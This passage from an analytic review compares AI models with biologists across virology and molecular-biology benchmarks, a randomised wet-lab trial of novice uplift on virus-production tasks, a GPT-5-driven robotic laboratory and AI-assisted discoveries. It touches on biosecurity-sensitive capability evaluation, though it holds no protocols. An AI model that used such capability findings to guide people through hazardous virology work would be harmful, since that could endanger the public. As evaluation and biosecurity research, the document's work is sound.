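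Newer models have moved further ahead. In April 2026 an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in the test's second edition, released in July. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. GLM-5.2's score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Reflection left out the questions with images.

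A model that scores 54% gets nearly half of the questions wrong according to the official answers, but some of those answers may be mistaken. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts. As with FrontierMath, wrong official answers would hold scores down, so scores could level off while models were still improving.

Each official answer records what a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how often a model reaches the same conclusion as a small group of specialists. SecureBio was surprised by how often individual virologists did not reach that conclusion. It suspects that the leading models do better because their training data contain advice from many people, scattered across papers, online forums and patents. Combining such advice is closer to recall than to discovery, but so is much of the advice that an experienced colleague gives.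 Removing questions that a web search could answer excludes only the simplest kind of recall, where one page contains the whole answer.

The best models beat every individual virologist who took the test, but the people who wrote and reviewed a question could presumably answer it. A model that scores 54% is therefore superhuman only in the sense that it does better than any one specialist across the whole range of questions. The specialists would do better than the model by pooling their knowledge. The comparison with individuals is probably more relevant in practice, because someone in a laboratory can rarely consult dozens of specialists. Only laboratory trials can show whether the models' advice improves real experiments.

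### Knowledge that few people have

AI models also outscore experts on knowledge tests outside virology. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory methods, again with no partial credit. According to SecureBio, the median expert scores below 33%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%, and the best downloadable model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored 59.3%.

World-Class Biology is meant to be much harder. Its 96 questions cover knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, including how to design certain experiments and how to apply findings from one species to another. Test-takers write their own answers, which graders check against a list of points they must include and errors they must avoid. Ben Mueller, Donoughe's colleague at SecureBio, calls the test the biological analogue of FrontierMath. Biologists with doctorates average under 14%, while GPT-5.6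 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5.

This human baseline is weak evidence that AI has passed the best biologists. If only a handful of people know the answer to a question, even excellent biologists outside that group will almost always get it wrong. AI should instead be compared with the specialists in each subject, who supplied the answers. Individual human scores can also be based on very few questions. When SecureBio compared the early version of GPT-5.5 with each expert on the questions that expert had attempted, only one expert did better than the model, and that expert had answered just two questions.

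FutureHouse ran into the same difficulty with LAB-Bench, an older and easier set of questions about reading papers, interpreting figures and reasoning about laboratory protocols. It warned that its human baseline might be unreasonably low for trained molecular biologists, and that human baselines might stop making sense as tests became harder. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

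Donoughe sees a more basic problem in having experts write the questions and check the answers. Once AI surpasses those experts, they can no longer tell whether an unexpected answer is a mistake or an improvement. He suggests testing AI on predictions about experiments that nobody has run yet. A cheaper version of this test uses existing data, as long as somebody already knows a fact about the data that the test-taker has to work out.

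### Analysing data

Scientists' conclusions make a poor answer key for data analysis because competent scientists can disagree. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works for only some patients. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A year later another group tested it in people at risk of diabetes and found no effect. An analysis that combined five groups of patients then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than the first paper claimed. A model that analysed any one of these datasets could be marked right or wrong depending on whose conclusion the examiner preferred.

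BioMysteryBench avoids this by asking about facts established independently of the analysis. For example, the test-taker receives measurements of gene activity in single cells and has to say which human organ the cells came from. The people who collected the cells know the answer. Other questions ask which gene the experimenters switched off, or which two samples came from the parents of a third. Specialists wrote the 99 questions and had to submit an analysis for each one showing that the data contain the relevant signal. Checking for a signal is easier when the answer is already known, so the specialists could set problems that nobody had solved from scratch.

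In Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark, the model works with real, messy data. It can install software, consult public databases and choose any method, and only its final answer counts. Anthropic also gave each question to up to five human experts. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, averaged 82.6% on the first group and 29.6% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8% and 5.2%.

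Taken together, Mythos Preview's two scores come to about 70% of all 99 questions:

(0.826 × 76 + 0.296 × 23) / 99 ≈ 0.70

Together, the experts solved 76 of the 99 questions, or 77%. But a question counted as solved if any one of up to five experts got it right, whereas the model's 70% is its average on a single attempt. An individual expert would presumably have scored well below 77%, so Anthropic's claim that its recent models are on a par with human experts is plausible, though the company was testing its own product.

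The result on the 23 hard questions sounds more impressive, since the model solved some that no expert on the panel could. Part of that contrast comes from how Anthropic chose the questions. If every question were equally difficult and each expert had a 25% chance of solving it, all five would fail with probability 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%, leaving roughly 23 of 99 questions unsolved by chance alone. The real questions surely differ in difficulty, but a sixth expert could probably solve some of the 23. The Decoder also notes that a larger or different panel might have solved more of them.

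The model's successes on the hard questions were also difficult to repeat. Each model attempted every question five times, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse the pattern. Among the questions that people could solve, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86% of those it solved at all at least four times. On the hard questions that figure fell to 44%, and another 44% of its successes were on questions it solved only once or twice. Anthropic reports the same contrast for Mythos Preview. Some questions, such as those about human organs, have few plausible answers, so an occasional success may be little more than a good guess.

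A model that is right only some of the time is much less useful in biology than in mathematics. If a model has a 20% chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%, and the proof checker Lean can identify the valid proof. A biologist who gets 20 different analyses of the same data has no such checker. Choosing the most common answer helps when the model is usually right, but often selects a wrong answer when the model is right only one time in five. A model can therefore achieve much better results in mathematics than in biology even if its first attempts are equally good in both.

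Models can do well on BioMysteryBench through recall as well as skilled analysis. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes immediately recognised a pattern or genetic sequence that the experts had to look up with specialised software. It could also combine facts from thousands of papers that would have taken a person weeks to assemble. In one case, its prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer. When Claude was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on, which is good scientific practice and requires more than memory.

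Genentech and Roche, two related drug companies, developed a similar test called CompBioBench at about the same time. Its designers altered real data, created artificial data, or scrambled and removed the labels, so that each of the 100 tasks has one known right answer. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 83%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 81%. With 100 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the three are effectively tied. They differed more on the hardest tasks, where Opus 4.6 scored 69%, GPT-5.4 59% and Gemini 49%.

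Those results make Anthropic's more credible because they come from companies that do not sell Claude. But CompBioBench's headline results include no human score, so they show that AI is good at this work, but not that it is better than people. Later scores may need more caution. Genentech's *CompBioBench v1 Leaderboard* warns that solutions posted online could interfere with future tests, since the models can search the internet.

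Both tests give the model a question with one answer and data that contain it, whereas a whole study is longer and less tidy. *BixBench3* (2026) gives an AI agent the raw data from one of 20 published studies, a general research objective, and guidance on methods from the original paper. It grades 138 pieces of work across the 20 studies. This tests whether AI can carry out a long analysis that somebody else has planned, which is valuable, but a leading biologist also has to do the planning.

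### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench*, by Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), tested that kind of choice directly. Their company, Gamow Labs, published the results in September. Despite the similar name, it is a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. It consists of 20 decisions that real laboratories faced in drug discovery and genomics. For each one, the AI agent receives the records that existed when the scientists had to decide, and it must commit to the next step without seeing what they concluded or did.

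Every task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision, and an agent's score is the average share of criteria it meets. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so how much its score would vary between attempts is unknown. The error ranges are wide (34% to 48% for GPT-6 Astra).

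The agents were much better at understanding old experiments than at choosing new ones. Across all five, they met 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. GPT-6 Astra met 56% of the criteria on interpreting measurements but only about 3% of the 70 on experimental design. Opus 5.5 did best on design, meeting 9% of those criteria.

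These low scores could mean that the agents lack judgement or that the criteria are unreasonable. To investigate, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence about each. Each sentence pointed the model to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. GPT-6 Astra then made the same choice as the laboratory in all five cases.

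One of the five tasks concerned a compound that kills cells. Soon after treatment, the cells showed a strong signal associated with inflammation, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused their death or merely accompanied it. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 of 20 criteria to 15.

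Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but do not reliably use it. The hints support this, since they contain no new biology. But whoever wrote each hint knew what the laboratory had decided and could see what the agent had missed. Telling a scientist to look first for the experiment that separates cause from coincidence supplies much of the judgement the test is meant to measure. A user who lacked that judgement would not know which hint to give.

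The results with hints still help in estimating how long the lag might last. If the models had lacked the biological knowledge, developers would have had to find new data, some of it from slow experiments. Teaching models to use knowledge they already have may be easier, perhaps by training them on many past decisions like these. The evidence from the hints is thin, because GPT-6 Astra attempted each hinted task only once, and on one of them its total score rose only from 35% to 40% even though it changed its main decision.

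When experiments are slow, ranking the best one second wastes time. A laboratory that runs two-week experiments one after another can do 26 in a year, but only 13 of them would be the best choice if it always ran a less useful one first. People can reduce this delay by choosing from the AI's list, so an agent that reliably includes the best experiment among its top two already helps an experienced biologist, although it cannot yet replace one.

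LabBench has other weaknesses. Gamow Labs announced the results without a human score, and biologists elsewhere might also have disagreed with the original laboratory. The laboratory's decision was not necessarily the best one, since it may have reflected the budget or the equipment available that week, and a different design might have worked just as well. Gamow Labs reworked any task that a solver, presumably an AI agent, passed too easily, which pushes scores down. The company offers to produce such tasks in large numbers for partners, so it benefits if people believe that AI needs more training in choosing experiments.

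SecureBio's experts formed a better impression of AI's plans. Three biologists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5. SecureBio reports that, given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study scientists had carried out. This was one impressive example from an informal, unscored assessment. It is also compatible with LabBench's results, because a model can list most of the experiments in a good study and still be poor at deciding which to run first. Two months later, SecureBio's experts examined GPT-5.6 Sol and found it a valuable assistant, but thought people were still necessary because of its "limitations in judgement and perspective".

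### Why the scores disagree

By September 2026, one report had found that AI beat every virologist tested, and another that AI failed most of the criteria for choosing an experiment. Both reports were accurate, but the tests measure different skills, compare AI with different baselines, and differ in who decides what is right.

| Test | Best overall result | Human result | Basis of the right answers |
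|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.1%, virologists on their own methods | Agreement among a few virologists |
| World-Class Biology | 68%, GPT-5.6 Sol | Under 14%, biologists with doctorates | Explanations by rare specialists |
| BioMysteryBench | About 70%, Claude Mythos Preview | 77%, best of up to five experts | Known facts about the data |
| CompBioBench | 83%, GPT-5.4 | None announced | The designers' own changes to the data |
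| LabBench | 41%, GPT-6 Astra | None announced | What one laboratory decided |

AI scores on these tests are hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. A score of 54% in virology is remarkable because specialists score 22.1%. A score of 41% on LabBench looks weak because people tend to assume that a good biologist would score close to 100%, which nobody has shown. If experienced biologists from other laboratories met only 35% of the criteria, the best agents would already be ahead of them. SecureBio found that scientists agree less than they think, so a low human score is quite possible. It seems less likely that biologists would fail all 13 criteria about which experiment to run first, as every agent did.

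The way designers select questions can also affect how AI compares with humans. SecureBio removed virology questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine, which makes the test harder for humans. Gamow Labs revised tasks that a solver found trivial, which makes the test harder for AI if the solver was an AI agent. If each group had used the other's filter, the virology result would probably look less superhuman and the LabBench result less weak. Both filters are reasonable, since a test that everybody passes is useless, but we can't tell from the scores how AI would do on an ordinary sample of biologists' work.

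Selection cannot explain everything, however, because the same agents took the whole of LabBench under the same conditions and were more than twice as good at identifying things as at choosing between options. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on the meaning of measurements and 3% on experimental design, though only in one test by one company. Some of the design criteria may require the laboratory's particular solution, but most of them would have to do so to explain a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that AI's biological judgement lags behind its biological knowledge.

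A small study could measure how far AI agents are behind experienced biologists. About 20 such biologists from outside the original laboratories could make the same 20 decisions from the same records, and each agent could repeat every task several times. Graders could then apply the same criteria to all the answers without knowing which came from people. Finding out whether the original laboratories chose well would also require wet-lab work, because somebody would have to run the rejected experiments and compare their results with those of the chosen ones.

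## What trials with people and laboratories have found

AI models that outscored virologists on written tests in 2025 gave beginners little measurable help in a laboratory that summer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. One of the models was o3, which had done very well on the Virology Capabilities Test.

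The participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques. Their five tasks modelled parts of producing a virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind often used in gene therapy. The researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. The researchers eased the standard for one task after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

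Only nine people completed all three core tasks. Four of them had AI (5.2% of that group) and five had only the internet (6.6%).

### What nine completions can show

The ratio of the two completion rates is

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

The estimated effect is that AI made people about a fifth less likely to finish, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The ratio would have been 1.23 if one person's result in each group had been different, giving five completions in the AI group and four in the other.

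Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, by the rule of thumb for noisy measurements, using a variance *σ*² of *p*(1 − *p*) for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*.

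Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, or about 21 of the 77 participants, but only four did. If the predicted rate had been right, the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million, so the trial's nine completions are enough to rule out that forecast. The forecasters also overestimated the internet group, so they probably erred partly by underestimating how hard the work is.

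| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.25 |
| Core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Core tasks, later model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks together, so that the tasks many people completed help to estimate the effect on those few did. Uplift means how much better people do with AI than with other resources, and the model estimates it at 1.42 times for a typical task. If 20% of beginners would succeed with the internet, about 28% would succeed with AI. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, and an effect above 2.6 times appears unlikely for AI models and users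 like these. This is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main measure would have been, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

AI users also got further before they stopped. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks more than finish them.

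### Why the models helped so little

The AI's advice was often wrong. In the DNA task, AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Beginners had little basis for noticing these errors, which an experienced biologist might have caught.

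Researchers at SecureBio and the policy institute RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, because the models often gave wrong advice. It also shows that a 2026 model recommended the right materials and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones.

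The length of the lag depends partly on whether the problem was bad advice or a lack of practical skill. Better models can correct bad advice within a year or so, but they can do little about a lack of skill. Some of the trial's results suggest that skill was less of a problem than expected. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that inexperience is a weak obstacle.

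Other results suggest that even correct written advice has limits. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two in five AI users never uploaded a picture to the model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

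The trial had no group that could send questions to a human expert, so it is hard to say how the models compare with biologists as advisers. If an expert answering by text could have got 30% of beginners through the core tasks, the models of 2025 were far behind. If the expert could have got only 7% through, the models were about as good as a specialist, and advising beginners from a distance is hard.

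### Beginners at a computer

Beginners gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

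The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Yet the two intervals do not overlap, since the laboratory interval for a typical task ends at 2.62. The ratios are not directly comparable because the studies differ in participants and in what they count as success, but the difference between computer and laboratory work probably explains much of the gap. A beginner at a computer can submit the model's answer as the finished product without understanding it, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to use the answer to produce living cells or a tube of DNA.

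Beginners often made the AI's answers worse. They scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI, according to Hindustan Times, while o3 scored 43.8% by itself. The study's results therefore depend on both the model's ability and the beginners' judgment about which answers to trust. This makes them useful for judging the risk from untrained people, but they provide little evidence of how close AI is to the best biologists.

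Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less time than the beginners had. The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, a few found questions from two of the tests online, and some had worked on evaluating language models before. None of these seems large enough to produce a fourfold difference.

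### The trials that are missing

By the end of 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised wet-lab trial that involved experienced biologists or used 2026 models. A literature search in May found no trial with experienced biologists, and Rodriguez and colleagues' work in November reused the conversations from 2025. Hands-on studies before Hong and colleagues' trial were rare, and those that measured more than a short task had ten participants or fewer.

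Experienced biologists might gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason trained researchers have reported successes with AI that their own participants did not have. But experts already know much of what a model can tell them, so they could also gain less.

Neither kind of trial would directly show whether AI is superhuman at getting wet-lab results. To test this, researchers could give the same technicians plans from an AI system and from leading biologists, with the same budget and deadline, and compare the results. Using skilled technicians would keep clumsy execution from obscuring the quality of the plans.

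The missing trials also make AI look further behind in biology than it may be. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February, after developers had released newer models. By contrast, dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Some of biology's apparent lag behind mathematics is therefore a delay in measurement, and a laboratory trial of today's models could reduce that apparent lag immediately.

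### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

An AI system can use robots instead of beginners to carry out experiments. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells.

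The process resembles the training loop for proofs, with robots in place of Lean. GPT-5 proposed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the robots could not make. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react and measured how brightly each mixture glowed, which shows how much protein it contains. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. It learned only by reading the results, whereas reinforcement learning would have changed the model itself.

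After six rounds in six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The project tested about 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that all of them were tested in the six rounds, but the preprint reports that only 29,527 of them were.

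People did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions. They prepared and loaded the ingredients, and when early measurements varied too much, they reformulated several solutions by hand. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed.

Before the fourth round, people gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and at the same time improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. The model deserves some credit, because it had suggested several ingredients that were important to the previous record before it saw that paper. But the project compared its mixtures with another team's published result, not with what human experts or an ordinary optimisation program could have achieved using the same robots.

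Smith and colleagues could not establish that an AI judge's scores identified better designs, which bears on the hope of replacing experiments with such judges. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's proposals. The best mixtures came from proposals with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in the two rounds when the proposals were not scored.

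### How much of the feedback problem this solves

The robots produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, which Smith and colleagues consider enough to support reinforcement learning. AI, then, no longer has a severe shortage of measurements for this problem. Results still arrive much more slowly than in mathematics, where a single computer that checks a proof every 10 seconds would check 36,000 in about four days.

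The number of rounds improved much less. Each reaction usually ran for 20 hours, so a laboratory running them back to back could fit more than 200 rounds into six months. The project completed six, so reaction time was not the limit. Each round covered between 32 and 146 plates of mixtures, and people had to prepare materials and fix problems along the way. The last three rounds took two months, so the loop can speed up with practice. If human preparation accounts for most of the delay, better automation could remove much of it.

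Protein production was also an unusually suitable problem. It has most of the properties Wei lists for easily checked tasks: everyone agrees that cheaper protein is better, the robots can test hundreds of mixtures together, and each result is a number that can be used to rank them. Repeated measurements were fairly consistent once the staff had fixed the solutions. A biologist who wants to know why a drug helps only some patients has none of these advantages.

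The winning recipes may not transfer well even to similar problems. Smith and colleagues tried one of them on 12 other proteins, and it produced only six in amounts that a standard test could detect. OpenAI acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that people had to handle ingredients and improve procedures.

A second automated laboratory has similar limits. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in *Nature*. Its AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, they stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations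 did not involve cells or animals.

Existing automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, according to James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems. He said in an interview for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that experiments with animals are much harder to automate and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Robots will therefore probably shorten the lag first for problems where a machine can mix liquids and read off a number.

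### Discoveries that people and AI share

Finding something new is closer to what the best biologists do than improving a recipe is. In 2025 FutureHouse announced that Robin, a system of several AI agents, had identified possible drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People chose the disease and carried out the experiments. Robin searched the literature, proposed a treatment strategy and drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested what to try next. Its leading candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, another eye disease.

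Robin covered more of the research process than most AI projects, including the choice of follow-up experiments. But the evidence came from cells in a dish, and only a clinical trial can show whether the drug helps patients. Finding a new use for a known drug is valuable, partly because doctors already know a good deal about its safety. It is also the kind of discovery that benefits most from reading the whole literature, like the overlooked connection in Amodei's CRISPR example.

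In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published in September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that two genes in viruses that infect bacteria were beside short repeated pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR.

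Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work, while the agents decided which leads to follow. The search took 21 hours, and the company estimated that an expert would have needed weeks or months. The company formed the research group in the spring and announced the result in late September, so the search took up a tiny part of the project's time.

Nobody yet knows what the system does. Early experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it, as they do CRISPR, but the preprint had not been peer reviewed when Anthropic announced it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments that Anthropic released. The discovery is in some ways at the stage CRISPR was at in the 1980s, but most oddities of this kind will not become important tools.

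A scientist at the University of Copenhagen then questioned how much of the discovery was Claude's. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had studied the system for four years without publishing, had been sharing its research with Claude, and says Anthropic's finding matches its own work. Anthropic's chief executive says a Stanford team had also independently described a similar but distinct system.

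The dispute depends on whether anything the Copenhagen team told Claude could have reached the agents that made the discovery. Using a chatbot does not by itself put a conversation into the training data of later models, but outsiders cannot easily check whether this one was included. If the information did reach the agents, the case is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries. If it did not, the agents independently found something that a group of specialists had considered worth four years of work. That would be impressive, but it would put Claude only level with those specialists. It also does not make sense to compare 21 hours with four years, because the Copenhagen team was presumably trying to understand the system as well as find it.

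In both cases, AI did the reading and searching, and people did the physical work. That division may not last, but it fits the idea that AI could direct superhuman biology before machines can carry it out. Neither case shows that AI already directs biology at a superhuman level, because nobody gave human experts the same problem and the same laboratory.

### More ideas than experiments

Many scientists say that AI has moved the delays in their work further towards the laboratory. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined data from about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists. The survey covered researchers in the United States and Britain (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

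The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall reports that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

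These figures are better evidence of what scientists believe than of how fast science is moving. The survey relied on respondents' own estimates and recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Google also sells the AI that many of them use. The survey covered many sciences, so the figures for experimental biology alone could differ. The extra hypotheses in a growing backlog may not be good ones, since AI makes poor hypotheses easier to produce too.

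Other surveys show the same imbalance between desk work and laboratory work. In spring 2026 the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, asked 300 leaders in the field where AI was delivering value. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% named regulatory documents, 21% research analysis, 13% automating workflows and experiments, and only 1% the wet lab. Those answers add up to 89%, so each person may have been choosing a single main area. If so, many could still see some value in the laboratory.

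*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, partly because a chatbot is easier to use at a desk than while handling samples. Among those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but scientists who sign up for such a plan are likely to be optimistic about AI.

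Faster models would do little to clear the backlog. When Reilly and colleagues tested models on choosing the next experiment, GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and Claude Opus 5.5 took about 35. If the experiment then takes two weeks, even the slower model's decision takes up less than 0.2% of the cycle.

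## Do abilities in different fields rise together?

Researchers have used different tests, graders and human baselines for mathematics and biology, so it is hard to say how far apart AI's abilities in them are. Some have instead applied one method to many fields. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks, which measures how similarly the two benchmarks order AI models. A correlation of 1 means that the orders match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

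A model that does well at mathematics therefore usually does well at other things too. But much of this correlation may come from the models' release dates, as Epoch AI warns. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything, so scores on two benchmarks that cover both years will correlate even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common. Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so there is no separate figure for biology.

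### Finding a common factor

Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not just how many abilities someone has.

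The usual tool for finding such a factor is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and combines the scores into one number per model:

*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*s*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here each *s* is the model's distance from the average on one benchmark, and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. The first component is the combination whose weights make *z* differ as much as possible between models. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

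If *k* benchmarks all had the same spread and every pair had the same correlation *r*, the first component would explain (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. For 20 benchmarks, that is 5% if they are unrelated and about 53% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variation in benchmark scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight, and the largest weights are similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. This pattern looks like a general capability. But many models had not been tested on many of the benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the nearest available data. That may make the scores look more orderly than they are.

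The second component was only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The other components were about the size that random data would produce.

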